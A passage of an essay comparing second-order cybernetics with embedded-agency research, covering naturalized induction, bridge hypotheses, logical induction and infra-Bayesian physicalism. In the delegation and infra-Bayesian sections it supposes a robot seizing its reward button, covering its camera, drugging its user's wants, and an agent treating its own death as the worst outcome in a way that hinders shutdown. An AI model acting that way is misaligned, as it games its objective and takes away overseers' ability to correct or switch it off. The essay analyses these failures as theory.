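They reply that they aren't predicting such failures, and don't expect a future machine to cause a disaster by being "bad at counterfactuals." They think the basic concepts people use to describe agents are wrong because they stop working once the agent is part of the world, and that developers of powerful systems who still relied on those concepts would be in a bad position. They compare themselves to a theorist who defends an abstract model against a programmer's complaint that nobody could run it. The theorist wants to understand something that will also matter for the programs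 people do run.

This answers the objection as stated, but if the research predicts no particular failure, then a machine that works well is no evidence against it, and it becomes hard to say when the research has succeeded. Demski and Garrabrant say that the arguments for why safety needs these concepts are fairly long. They leave those arguments aside and present the work as an intellectual puzzle.

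The engineer's objection has weakened in one respect since 2018. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that several AI agents may be instances of the same underlying model. The case of two robots running one program is then fairly ordinary. The paper also observes that today's agents built on large pretrained models predict their own actions along with their observations. In this respect, they are less like Alexei than AIXI is.

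### The research by 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski and Garrabrant worked, no longer has a team for this research. MIRI had concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. According to its end-of-year update for 2024, it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards communications and governance in 2023. In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. It explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about whether such work would produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing.

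That judgement is about deadlines and leaves open whether the problems are real. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion still called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency.

Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He planned to keep studying when a self-modifying agent will preserve properties that matter for safety, and he asked readers to support him through the subscription site Patreon. Someone who had been helping the former team find a home commented on MIRI's June newsletter that a new network for them had attracted only relatively small amounts of money.

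The work did continue, but it became more scattered. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page, an index of posts on the forum where much of this research appears, includes announcements of meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026 and of a fellowship run by a group called Dovetail. Vanessa Kosoy, who has developed a different mathematical approach to naturalized induction, posted papers on sequence prediction in April, July and September 2026. Although the index is good evidence that people are still working, it is hard to judge their progress from it.

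The most substantial recent attempt to solve Demski and Garrabrant's problem came from Google. Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, cite the pair and replace AIXI's list of environments with a list of "universes", each containing both the agent and its surroundings. Their agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will see, so its action can be evidence about what others will do. An agent facing an exact copy of itself can infer that if it cooperates, the copy will too, and so can choose to cooperate.

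Reflective oracles, devices that can answer questions about programs that consult them in turn, allow the agent's list of hypotheses to include the true universe. This restores realizability, and with it the guarantees about learning, by making the list richer. Wyeth and Hutter note that agents of this type still need unlimited computing power. The new agent is an advance on AIXI because it is inside its universe and can reason about itself there, but it still isn't smaller than its universe in the way that Emmy is.

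Wyeth and Hutter's line of work got its own institution in July 2026, when AIXI Labs, a non-profit in London, announced itself as a safety organization built on AIXI and the mathematics behind it. Its core team is Wyeth as director, Hutter as research director and Aram Ebtekar as research scientist. According to its job advertisement, the group plans to prove safety claims about idealized agents and then apply the strongest ideas to agents based on language models. If that works, it would give the engineer a better answer than Demski and Garrabrant could in 2018.

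## Do the two traditions include the same thing, and for the same reason?

Von Foerster wanted the person who describes a system to appear in the description. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory in which a machine is part of its own environment, but they usually leave the theorist out. The two aims would lead someone building a machine to do different things, though they sound alike in the abstract.

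Suppose an engineer designs a robot to keep the floor clear in an old man's flat so that he doesn't trip. In her first description, she lists a camera, an arm, wheels and a map of the rooms. She writes that the robot's purpose is to remove clutter, and she works out what the camera will show after each command to the motors. She has treated the flat much as Alexei treats his video game, and she hasn't mentioned herself.

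### What each tradition would add

A theorist of embedded agency would add facts about the robot. Its arm casts a shadow that it may mistake for a sock, its wheels leave marks on the floor, and planning a route uses battery power that it also needs for driving. Its map has to fit into its memory, and next month's software update may change how it plans. So the robot's model of the flat has to include the robot itself, as an object that can block a doorway or break. The engineer can add all this without writing anything about herself.

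A second-order cybernetician would start with the word "purpose". In Paris, von Foerster quoted Wiener's remark that a system's behaviour "may be interpreted as directed toward the attainment of a goal", and an interpretation needs an interpreter. In the terms he took from Pask, the engineer has stipulated the robot's purpose and should now stipulate her own. She may want to prevent falls, or her employer may want to sell the robot to relatives who like a tidy room. The choice of purpose affects the design, because a newspaper on the armchair makes the room look untidy but can't trip anyone. Whether something is "clutter" also depends on who is judging, which makes it more like a painting's obscenity, von Foerster's example, than its width.

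Glanville's *Second Order Cybernetics* notes that a thermostat's heater also makes the sensor switch, though people usually say that the sensor controls the heater. Glanville concludes that "controller" and "controlled" are roles that an observer assigns. The old man may likewise start dropping things because he knows the robot will pick them up, in which case he partly controls the robot.

Glanville also finds it inconsistent that we recognize a loop between the sensor and the heater, then describe the whole thermostat as though there were no loop between it and us. He compares this to reports of optics experiments that leave out how the experimenter moved the lens and screen until he got the result he wanted. The engineer probably also adjusted the software until the robot behaved well, so she should report how many versions she tried and how she judged them. This is good advice, but a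 careful engineer might give it without knowing about cybernetics.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, takes the same approach to current systems. It describes people and AI as adapting to each other, and argues that machines, people and society together produce the conditions for alignment. It assigns norms and institutions to a third order of cybernetics, which von Foerster had thought would create nothing new. In the robot's case, this approach would include the old man's changing habits and perhaps the firm's insurers. These influences are real, but the engineer also needs to know which of them are large enough to matter, and she can't learn that from the general claim that everyone is inside the loop.

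In a 1976 interview that Silverman quotes, Bateson explained that in his drawing of the cybernetic picture, "the engineer is outside the box" and Wiener is inside it, because Wiener's science covered the whole circuit. Silverman contrasts this kind of drawing, in which a circle encloses both the observer and the object, with one of a person inside a context such as a family. To depict von Foerster's view, we need the first kind, with the engineer and her robot in one circle, while Demski and Garrabrant's view needs the second, with a robot in place of the person and a flat in place of the family.

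### Where the theorist stands

Anyone looking at Demski and Garrabrant's cartoon of Emmy sees her and her world together, from a position she could never occupy. Demski and Garrabrant recognize this difficulty when they suggest that "from 'outside' we always have a dualistic perspective".

The engineer can see this in her own tests. She runs two control programs in the same simulated flat, finds that one drives into the rug and the other goes round it, and keeps the better one. To compare them, she has already divided the simulation into a flat and a slot for a program. Demski and Garrabrant think that making this division is most of the work of comparing programs.

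The robot can't make the comparison in the same way, because it has only ever been itself. Suppose it reads its own code and becomes certain that it will go round the rug. It then gives driving over the rug a probability of zero. The usual formula for what would happen if it did drive over the rug is

P(outcome | over) = P(outcome and over) / P(over) = 0/0,

which has no value. The engineer never meets this problem, because she can always run the other program.

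She is outside the simulation, just as a theorist is outside a puzzle he has made up, so her position is not a mistake. An outside position becomes a problem when a theory of embedded agents depends on someone being outside the whole world. Demski and Garrabrant object to Orseau and Ring's 2012 definition of intelligence for this reason. It relies on a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and chooses an agent to put into it, whereas embedded agents, they argue, can't step outside the universe to think about how to think.

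Von Foerster could have agreed with that objection and applied it to the people making it, since theorists are also small parts of a large world, with limited memories and mistaken ideas. Demski and Garrabrant don't discuss themselves in this way, but I don't think that is inconsistent. A complete theory of embedded reasoning would apply to them without naming them, which is all that von Foerster's argument about the brain requires. The theory would not satisfy his moral demand that they take responsibility for what they do.

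### The designer as an embedded agent

The two traditions overlap in the problem of robust delegation, because the theory there includes the engineer. Demski and Garrabrant describe three versions. In one, a human tries to build an AI system she can trust to help with her goals. In another, an agent tries to make sure it can trust its future self. In the hardest, an AI system builds a successor more intelligent than itself.

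They then call the view that these are separate problems "itself a dualistic view". To an embedded agent, its future self is just another part of the environment. On this account, the engineer's relation to her robot is roughly like her relation to herself in ten years. In both cases, she wants something she can't fully predict to keep serving her present goals.

She has to trust the robot without knowing exactly what it will do, because if she had to work out its every movement in advance, it would save her little work. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive through a strange city, where you choose the route but not every step. Formal versions of such trust can fail in opposite ways. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning are inconsistent, for reasons connected with Löb's theorem, while agents that trust their future selves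 without any reason may put a task off forever. A robot of the second kind could leave the rubbish every day, trusting that it would take it out tomorrow.

The engineer also can't say exactly what she wants. If she scores the robot by how few objects its camera sees on the floor, it may push everything under the bed. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. If she instead presses a reward button whenever she is pleased, a sufficiently capable robot will try to take over the button. She could have the robot learn what the old man wants, but then it might change him so that he wants something easier to provide. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people want only the drug.

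If the robot's own camera rates the room, a cloth over the lens could produce a perfect rating. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a possible repair, proposed by Tom Everitt and colleagues, in which feedback about one state comes from a different state. A rating made while the lens was clear could then show that covering it was a bad idea. Demski and Garrabrant write that the challenge, in some sense, is to put the original agent "in the feedback loop in the right way", which a second-order cybernetician could also have written.

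But von Foerster treats the designer's purpose as something she stipulates, and sees stipulating it as part of her autonomy, whereas Demski and Garrabrant treat it as something she may describe wrongly. The second view is more useful here, because an engineer who sincerely writes "prevent falls" hasn't decided what the robot should do about a rug that the old man loves and often trips over.

Von Foerster asked the designer to observe herself, but in Demski and Garrabrant's account of delegation, the robot also has to observe the designer. They ask the reader to imagine helping a toddler whose ideas about the world make little sense, and who can seem to want almost anything if you ask the right questions. The designer might look like that to a much more capable machine.

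Von Foerster's own rule was to act to increase the number of choices. It gives a good reason not to drug the old man, because the drug would leave him with only one thing to want. But the rule would be subject to Goodhart's law if it were given as an instruction to a powerful machine. For example, a robot that maximized the old man's options might never throw anything away.

### A choice or a physical fact

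For alignment theorists, the robot is part of the flat just as the sofa is. Von Foerster treated being part of the universe as something each person has to choose to believe.

In Paris, von Foerster called a question decidable if the framework in which we ask it already fixes the answer. For example, arithmetic settles whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two. Where no framework compels an answer, we are free to choose one and must take responsibility for it. He summed this up as "Only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." One question he considered undecidable was whether he was apart from the universe or part of it. If he was apart from it, he would watch it unfold through a peephole, and if he was part of it, he would change himself and the universe whenever he acted.

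As he describes it, the second case is a matter of fact. When the robot picks up a sock, the sock moves and the battery runs down, so the robot has changed both the flat and itself. The same is true of the engineer when she picks one up, whatever she chooses to believe, so the alignment theorists are right on the physical question.

Von Foerster's category of undecidable questions was also too wide. He called the origin of the universe undecidable because nobody was there to watch it, but nobody watched the Alps form either, and geologists have good evidence about how they did. Gödel's theorem, which he mentioned briefly, doesn't support his claim, because it concerns formal systems and doesn't imply that some questions about the physical world have no answer.

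Von Foerster probably cared about the better question of whether the engineer regards the old man's accidents as events she watches or events she takes part in. Knowing that she is made of atoms doesn't commit her to either view, and no measurement would. But calling this a free choice weakens von Foerster's moral case. If her robot drops a pan on the old man's foot because she designed the gripper badly, she took part in the accident however she chooses to see it. Von Foerster could reply that she is responsible for choosing to see herself as a spectator, but the old man's complaint is simply that her gripper hurt him.

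Alignment theorists can choose how to model the robot. Demski and Garrabrant call dualism an approximation that is "especially prone to breaking down as AI systems become smarter". A simple robot vacuum may work well with a model of the room that leaves out the vacuum itself. Glanville similarly considers first-order cybernetics a limited case that works when the link back from the observed to the observer is weak enough to ignore. He compares it to Newton's physics, which is still good enough for flights to the Moon.

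This is a closer parallel than anything in von Foerster's discussion of undecidable questions. But physicists can calculate the error in Newtonian mechanics. The relative error is of the order of v²/c², where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. At about 11 kilometres a second, the speed of a flight to the Moon, that is roughly one part in a billion. Neither Glanville nor Demski and Garrabrant offer a comparable formula for the error from leaving out the observer or the agent.

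### Different aims and different tests

The main contrasts are these:

| | Second-order cybernetics | Embedded agency |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the account | The person who describes the system | The machine that chooses and acts |
| Aim | People take responsibility for their descriptions and actions | People have good reason to be confident in future AI systems |
| View of knowledge | Observers construct the reality they describe | There is one world, and a model of it can be wrong |
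| Sign of success | People can say who made a choice, and have more choices | Theorists understand Emmy as well as they understand Alexei |

The two traditions use different tests because they have different aims. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations about as strong as those Bayesian reasoning gives agents outside it. They hope this theory will let future developers analyse their systems without relying heavily on trial and error. The standard is very demanding, but mathematicians could recognize a proof that met part of it.

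Von Foerster offered no standard of that kind, but he complained about institutions in which "it is impossible to localize responsibility", and this suggests a practical test. If the robot throws away a letter, the old man should be able to find the person who decided that letters on the floor were clutter. Proving theorems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to pass this test.

The two groups also disagree about whether there is a reality for a description to match. Glanville writes that second-order cybernetics either gives up the aim of objectivity or reconsiders what objectivity means. He reports von Foerster's view that observers construct their realities, and tells a story in which the philosopher John Searle was anxious that trees and rocks should outlast him, and von Foerster wondered how that could possibly matter to Searle.

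The engineer may want the old man to be safe after her own death, although she will never observe whether he is. Alignment theorists also want machines to have goals about the world, not just about what they observe. A robot whose only goal was to see a clear floor could achieve it by putting a photograph of one in front of its camera.

Demski and Garrabrant assume a world that exists whatever anyone thinks of it. When they say that the true universe is missing from an agent's hypotheses, they take for granted that there is one. They do question how an agent should describe it. In one approach to naturalized induction, each of the agent's hypotheses presents a world as if seen from outside. They connect this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere" and concede that it is "perhaps a strange thing to do". But their doubt is about the form of the hypotheses and doesn't support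 the idea that observers construct reality.

Demski and Garrabrant come closer to the cyberneticians when they discuss values. They think it seems fair to say that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, the kind that contain tables and chairs. A physicist could list every atom in the flat without mentioning clutter. So both groups can agree that clutter depends on how people divide up the world. Demski and Garrabrant want the robot to divide it up as the old man does, and he can tell the robot when it gets this wrong.

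### Is the difference only verbal?

Someone could object that this comparison overstates the difference between "observer" and "agent", since engineers and robots both observe and act. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) lists features that recur across many kinds of observer, including perception, action, feedback, an internal model, a boundary and self-monitoring. An engineer has all of these, and a good robot could too. The paper's examples of second-order cybernetics include a neural network that adjusts its own connections in response to errors.

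The founding texts give the objection more support. Von Foerster's observer is also a "participant actor", and one of his maxims was that if you want to see, you should learn how to act. Demski and Garrabrant ask how humans manage to take the ten dollars. Perhaps both groups were asking how a part of the world can understand the world that contains it, and differed only in which part they started with.

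Much of this is correct. The general question covers both the engineer and the robot, and a solution for one might help with the other. But the neural network is a poor example, because it changes in response to errors but need not represent itself, and people chose both the measure of error and the method of adjustment. AIXI has perception, action, feedback and an internal model, yet it is the standard example of a dualistic agent. A system can therefore have most of the features on the list without having to reason about itself as part of the world.

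The engineer's case also shows that each kind of inclusion can occur without the other. She could publish a frank account of her purposes and her employer's, and the robot might still chase its own shadow. Solving that problem completely wouldn't tell the old man who had decided that his newspaper was clutter.

Exchanging the words "observer" and "agent" also changes the practical advice. Von Foerster wanted observers to be free to set their own purposes, so if the robot is an observer in his sense, the engineer should let it choose its own. Demski and Garrabrant want almost the opposite, a successor that keeps serving the original goals and allows its makers to modify it. Von Foerster was talking about people in a society, and he probably wouldn't have extended this freedom to a machine like this one. But that restriction is itself a difference in meaning, because his observers have to answer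 for what they do, whereas an agent in alignment theory only has to choose actions in pursuit of a goal.

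## How can a reasoner learn a model of a world that contains it?

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning from experience a model of the world that includes the learner. "Induction" here means predicting future data from past data, and "naturalized" means the learner counts as part of nature. AIXI can't do this, and the usual example used to show why is a falling anvil.

### The anvil problem

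Suppose the old man's robot could run AIXI, and a heavy anvil stands on a shelf above its computer. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses simulate a flat with a shelf, an anvil and a metal box underneath. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of these programs can contain it, and none represents the box as the computer running AIXI. AIXI therefore expects to take its next turn even if the anvil crushes the box. *Naturalized Induction*, an index page on the Alignment Forum, lists formalizing this "anvil problem" among the field's tasks.

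AIXI won't necessarily let the anvil fall. It might notice that small knocks to the camera darken the picture and lower its reward, and infer that a big knock would do worse. The mathematics also allows for the exchange between agent and environment to stop. Wyeth and Hutter explain that this is why the probabilities in the theory may add up to less than one. If the possible next observations have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the missing 0.1 is the chance that no further observation comes.

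But from this AIXI can learn only that its observations may stop, not that its reasoning takes place in the box. A person can expect to die without having experienced death, because she has seen what happens to other people and knows that she is like them. AIXI could watch a hundred computers get crushed and still be unable to consider that it runs on one. It would have even more trouble foreseeing a blow that scrambled its program but left it running. Orseau and Ring (2012) similarly argue in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its code.

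### A bridge between colours and tiles

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, proposed that a reasoner should keep three things apart: what it experiences, what it thinks the universe is like, and a "bridge hypothesis" that connects them. He wrote the post from notes by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees cyan, yellow and magenta in groups of four and has to predict the next group:

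CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY, …

Cai supposes that it lives in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is white, grey or black, and Cai is the black tile in the middle. It assumes the four colours come from its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, in that order. Under these assumptions, two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
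| Laws | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but in some positions white turns black or black turns white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypothesis A has complicated laws and a simple bridge, while B has simple laws and a more complicated bridge. The last row comes from applying each set of laws once more. If the western tile looks magenta next, A is wrong.

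Until then, Cai needs a prior that covers bridges as well as laws. Suppose A takes 30 bits for its laws and 6 for its bridge, and B takes 20 and 12. The totals are 36 and 32, so a prior like AIXI's would make B 2⁴ = 16 times as probable as A. If the prior counted only the laws, B would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable. Bensinger warns that ignoring the complexity of bridges would justify absurd theories, such as a universe consisting of one apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. Demanding very simple bridges is also a mistake, because the reasoner would then conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its experiences.

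The bridge is necessary because "cyan" and "black tile" are different kinds of thing. Demski and Garrabrant credit Caspar Oesterheld (2017) with describing this as a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". In programming, a "type" is a kind of value, such as a number or a date, and checking whether a number equals a date is a type error. Calling the black tiles "cyan" wouldn't help, since Cai would still have to compare the cyan it sees with the cyan it supposes is out there. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output observations directly, which makes the bridge easy to miss. A program that simulates a flat still contains one, because it must also pick out the camera and turn the camera's state into pixels.

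Bridges can also connect a reasoner with its own hardware. An AI system that can sense how much memory it is using has evidence that the universe contains a computer with at least that much memory. Bensinger objects to building in one fixed bridge because the designers aren't certain of the right one themselves and the hardware may change. If the old man's robot had a fixed bridge and someone fitted it with a camera that swapped red and blue, it would have to conclude that the furniture had changed colour.

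Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure that the three-part structure is right, and they note that we don't imagine babies learning this way. Their doubt about the design is fair, but a reasoner with a different design would still have to connect what it senses with what it believes, even if it never made the connection explicit.

### How much of the world fits in a memory

Cai's picture of itself as a single black tile can't be complete, because a tile with three possible shades couldn't carry out Cai's reasoning. Every embedded reasoner has to simplify like this to some extent.

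Suppose an agent's 8-bit memory is part of a 12-bit world. The memory has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, which have to represent all 2¹² = 4,096 states of the whole world, memory included. Each memory state therefore corresponds to 4,096/256 = 16 world states on average, however the agent encodes what it knows.

The agent can still know its surroundings, because only 4 of the 12 bits lie outside its memory and it could use 4 of its own bits to copy them. It wouldn't need to copy its memory, which it can read directly. Copying the outside bits would leave it just 4 bits for laws, goals and plans. The average of 16 is still correct because it counts every arrangement of the 12 bits, including those in which the copy is wrong. In a world of 100 bits, the same memory would leave an average of 2⁹² states open, and no method of copying could overcome that.

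Storing uncertainty about the world's state takes even more memory than storing the state itself. A Bayesian has to keep track of which states are still possible. To be able to record any combination of them, it needs one bit for each of the 4,096 states, which is 512 times the agent's memory. So a small agent has to lump states together. The old man's robot can remember that there is a sock by the sofa without remembering how each thread lies.

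### What a small reasoner can still know

The size limit is easy to overstate. Bensinger wrote in a footnote that an agent can't represent itself completely, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, and so on forever. That is right about a running record of everything in its memory. It is wrong about the agent's program, because a program can contain its own complete source code. An instruction in English can do the same:

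Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A line of instructions can tell its reader to print that exact line. It does this by using the same words once as an instruction and once as text to copy, which avoids the regress of a line that contains a full copy of itself, which contains another copy, and so on. Programmers call a program that does this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The technique lets an agent reason about its own code without needing a memory larger than itself.

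A small reasoner can also know the laws of a large world. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells changes step by step. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Those rules fit into one sentence however big the grid is. But there is generally no better way to learn whether a particular cell will be alive after a million steps than to work through them. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

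So a small reasoner's list of hypotheses can include the truth, as a short description. But Bayes' rule needs P(e | h), the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. A reasoner who can't work out what a hypothesis predicts doesn't know how much to change its probability when the evidence arrives. Uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs is called logical uncertainty. For example, every digit of π is already determined, but before anyone has computed a very distant digit, it seems sensible to assign a 10% probability to its being 7.

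Treating proofs as ordinary evidence doesn't work well. Demski and Garrabrant explain that no computable set of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough theory. A Bayesian who updates on one proof after another may therefore swing back and forth instead of settling. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, which relaxes the traditional Bayesian requirement that no series of bets could guarantee the reasoner a loss. It does this partly by considering only bets that someone could work out quickly. Logical induction is progress on one part of the problem, but it doesn't tell the reasoner which part of the world is the reasoner itself.

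### Choosing the agent's first state

Orseau and Ring considered the problem from the designer's point of view. They began with a "space-embedded" agent, whose code and memory lie in the environment, where other things can alter them. An outside computer with unlimited power still runs the code. They found that no agent learning from rewards can do well in every environment of this kind. Because an environment can read an agent's code, for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

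In their "space-time-embedded" version, the environment also runs the agent. Let πₜ be the agent's whole state at step t, its program and memory together. Its value is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the agent's next state, given its past states. The utility u scores what has happened so far, and γₜ weights step t. The best agent is the initial state π₁ with the highest value among those up to some maximum length. The formula has no actions or observations, because the environment turns one state into the next.

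Their example is an agent in the Game of Life, a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns drift in from outside and can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, so the agent may have to detect and dodge these patterns. This agent can face an anvil problem properly because its destruction is an ordinary event in the world that ρ describes.

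But the formula ranks agents without specifying how any of them learns. Orseau and Ring say their definition "circumvents" self-reference by computing each agent's value and picking the best agent, which will handle self-reference as well as it needs to. Someone outside the world has to do the computing and picking, which is what Demski and Garrabrant objected to. Orseau and Ring saw part of this difficulty. They write that only the processes that set the agent's initial program exercise genuine choice, then add that the programmers belong to the environment too. They also admit that people know very little about ρ, the universe we live in.

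Wyeth and Hutter think the space-time version captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Agents that reason in this setting also have problems with self-reference. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed this in one model based on formal logic, where a simple self-modifying agent could end up like the robot that never takes out the rubbish.

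In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015), Soares separated the problem of achieving goals from the problem of induction, in which an agent must use its sensory data to infer a universe that "embeds (and computes) the agent". This requires more than predicting the next observation, because two programs might predict the same observations forever while only one of them describes a universe containing a computer that runs the agent.

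### Finding out which programs the world runs

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) tries to do without separate bridge rules, partly because of how AIXI would handle a towel thrown over its camera. The event is very easy to describe in terms of observations, as "every pixel is black". AIXI can therefore add "when every pixel is black, the laws of physics change" to a good hypothesis using only a few extra bits. If the addition takes 10 bits, the altered hypothesis keeps about a thousandth of the original's weight, which is far too much. In physical terms, the event is a complicated arrangement of towel, lens and atoms, so a hypothesis in which physics changed at that moment would be enormously long.

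They also argue that AIXI can't make use of theories about its own origin. People count the theory of evolution's explanation of why we exist as evidence for it, but AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it has nothing to explain.

In their theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about physical states and about what programs output. An operation called the bridge transform then works out which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program to the extent that physical facts depend on its output. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and may control a lamp. If the output is 0, the lamp is on with probability 0.9, and if it is 1, with probability 0.2. The two cases overlap by

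min(0.9, 0.2) + min(0.1, 0.8) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3,

so the probability that the world isn't running the program is at most 30%. If the lamp behaved in the same way whatever the output, it would give no reason to think that the program was running at all. The agent can get its own source code by quining, so it can locate itself by asking on which inputs the world runs that code.

The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds missing from the agent's list. Kosoy says in episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022) that she and her collaborator devised it to analyse learning when nobody can assume that the list contains the true environment. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent keeps a set of them and chooses the action with the best worst case. Such a set also lets the agent be properly undecided about a program's output. If it were already certain of the output, it could not tell from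 any physical fact whether the world was computing it.

Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform has several sensible properties, such as giving a more informative result for a more informative hypothesis. They had not yet proved that their agent learns better than AIXI does. The transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a closer look at the world might always reveal it. They found that the agent must therefore never consider a world worse because more programs run in it. A selfish agent of this kind would regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and could never object to extra copies of itself. They concede that this is a problem for getting such an agent to shut down, and that people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing.

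A variant from 2025 removes the restriction by keeping only the possibilities in which the world runs no more programs than it has to. Kosoy and Appel mentioned a similar way around it in 2021 but called it "cheap", because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. If they were right, allowing more humanlike preferences makes the agent worse at learning. The restriction still seems worse, since designers would want to be able to switch such a machine off.

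### Learning about oneself from one's own actions

Other researchers have tried to do without a model of physics. The joint AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter analysed and the agent that Meulemans and colleagues built on reflective oracles both predict a single history of actions and observations. They need no separate bridge because their hypotheses are already about what the agent does and sees.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose it has two equally probable hypotheses, and it had a 90% chance of pressing the left button under the first and a 10% chance under the second. When it presses left, the odds move to nine to one in favor of the first, before the world has responded. Ordinary AIXI would learn nothing from its own press. An agent that learns from its actions could in principle discover that a knock on its casing makes its choices erratic, which is a first step toward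 solving the anvil problem.

The reasoner may also learn about other agents. Meulemans and colleagues proved that a prior favouring short programs always makes an agent's policy somewhat informative about its environment, because similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than unrelated ones. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and an unrelated one takes another 1,000, a universe with both takes about 2,000. A universe with two copies of the first might take only 1,010, so the prior makes it about 2⁹⁹⁰ times as probable.

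Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. No one has shown as good a result for AIXI itself. But Wyeth and Hutter don't know how an agent with unlimited computing power would treat improvements to itself. A history of actions and observations also doesn't directly describe the box under the anvil. An agent that cares about the old man, rather than only what its camera shows, still has to work out which part of its model represents him.

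### Would a theory of its own writing have been enough?

Von Foerster demanded that a theory of the brain explain how the theory itself came to be written. This demand and naturalized induction both require that a reasoner's beliefs about the world allow for a reasoner who could come to hold them. Von Foerster began his history of brain theories with Aristotle, who thought that the brain cooled the blood. Aristotle's theory fails von Foerster's test because an organ for cooling blood couldn't have written it. Bensinger uses the same mistake to show that reasoners don't start out knowing what physical system does their reasoning.

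The test can reject a theory but often can't choose between two that pass. Both of Cai's hypotheses include Cai in the world, and both explain equally well how Cai came to hold them, but they predict different colours. To choose between them, Cai needs a list of hypotheses, a rule for changing its confidence in them, and a bridge between them and its experience. Von Foerster asked for none of these in his papers of 1979 and 1991, because he was describing what a finished theory must cover, and a scientist who has one already knows which brain is hers.

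Maturana came closer to the idea of a bridge hypothesis. In 1970, he used the example of a cat and a bird to separate the activity of the cat's sensors from the word "bird" in an observer's description. Bensinger and Oesterheld described much the same mismatch over forty years later, though philosophers had worried about the relation between experience and matter long before any of them. Maturana only warned scientists about the mismatch, whereas Bensinger wanted a machine to state the link between the two descriptions as a hypothesis, give it a probability and revise it.

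Cyberneticians built machines that learned. Ross Ashby's homeostat of 1948 had four connected units, and when a reading strayed too far from its normal range, a switch selected new settings at random until the machine became stable. This is a learning rule of a sort, but the homeostat had no hypotheses about itself or anything else. It also belongs to first-order cybernetics. Mick Ashby's regulator has a model of itself, but the claim that a regulator should have one doesn't provide a rule for learning it from raw observations.

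Such a rule may exist elsewhere in cybernetics, since Pask and others wrote a great deal about learning. To solve naturalized induction, the rule would have to let a machine work out from what it senses which part of the world it is, without knowing this at the start.

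## What happens when a prediction changes what it predicts?

A reasoner's predictions are events in the world, and they can change what happens next. This would still be a problem for a reasoner that had learned which part of the world it was, and more memory couldn't solve it. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the problem with a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong. If the map shows the road passing north of a hill, they will take it south, and vice versa.

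The mapmaker may know everything about the builders and still be unable to publish an accurate map. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2009) analyse cases with this structure. Write P for the predicted route and A for the actual one. An accurate map requires P = A, but the builders make sure that A = not-P. Together these give

P = not-P,

which neither route satisfies.

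Suppose the mapmaker prints "north" whenever he can't find a correct answer. Anyone who knows this, including him, can work out that the road will go south. He can write "south" in his diary as long as the builders never read it, but if he prints it on the map, it becomes false. Rummens and Cuypers therefore distinguish "external predictability", which they think holds in any deterministic world, from "embedded predictability", which requires part of the world to predict the rest. The laws and starting conditions already fix both the prediction P and the outcome A, so requiring them to match adds a condition that the world may not meet. An outsider's prediction isn't an event in the world, so nothing stops it from matching A.

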